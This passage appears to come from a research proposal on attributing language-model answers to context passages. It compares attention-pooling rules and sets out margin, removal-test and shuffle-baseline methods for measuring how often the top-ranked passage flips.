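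Researchers could compute the attention weights once, then try other head sets or token operators without running the model again. Inseq, an open-source attribution library, already returns attention separately for every layer and head. At 32,000 tokens, it would be more practical to recompute only the rows for the answer tokens. For a model with 1,024 heads, averaging over each of the three sets of answer tokens leaves about 98 million numbers per question, or roughly 400 megabytes at four bytes each.

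The same saved attention weights work for both equal and unequal passage lengths, because passage boundaries matter only in the pooling. One version would split the context every 100 tokens and the other at paragraph breaks. The sum and the mean must rank equal-length passages identically, so any difference in which passage comes first would reveal a mistake in the code. How often the top passage differs between the sum and the mean when the context is split into paragraphs would directly measure the effect of length.

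Telling clear flips from near-ties requires a margin, such as the gap between the top two scores divided by the top score. In the three-passage example, this margin is 49% for the sum and 73% for the maximum, so the winners differ but both are clear. For the top-5 mean, it is 21%. AT2 scores can be negative, which can make this division meaningless, so for AT2 the gap could be divided by the standard deviation of the passages' scores instead. Because margins from different rules are not directly comparable, the study could count a flip as clear only if each rule's margin is above the median for that rule.

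A removal test can show whether a flip matters. For each disputed question, the researchers would delete each rule's top passage separately and compare the drops in the answer's log-probability. If the 48 rules produce three different top passages, this takes three extra runs. A much larger drop for one passage would favor the rules that rank it first. If deleting either of two passages caused a large drop, the answer would depend on both, and ranking either first would be defensible.

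If neither removal had much effect, the next step would be to delete both passages together. A large drop would suggest that they contain the same information, so the flip would be harmless, while a small drop would suggest that the model could have answered without either. As in earlier removal tests, AT2 should have some advantage here.

Researchers should also run removals on a random sample of questions where the rules agree. Otherwise the test couldn't detect a bias that all the rules share, such as scoring passages near the start too high.

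The flip rates also need a baseline, which could come from shuffling the passages and applying the same pooling rule again. This would show how often the top passage changes for reasons unrelated to pooling. For example, if the sum and the mean disagree on 15% of questions but shuffling changes the top passage under the sum on 25%, the choice between sum and mean is not the main source of instability. After shuffling, the model should process the original answer again instead of generating a new one, because the new answer could be different.

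About 500 questions would be enough to estimate a flip rate of 20% to within 3.5 percentage points. They should include answers that copy a phrase, answers that paraphrase several paragraphs, and answers that combine documents, with a separate flip rate for each type. If the types are equally common, each rate would have a margin of error of about six points. Existing comparisons mostly use short answers or planted text, so a low overall rate could hide frequent flips on summaries.
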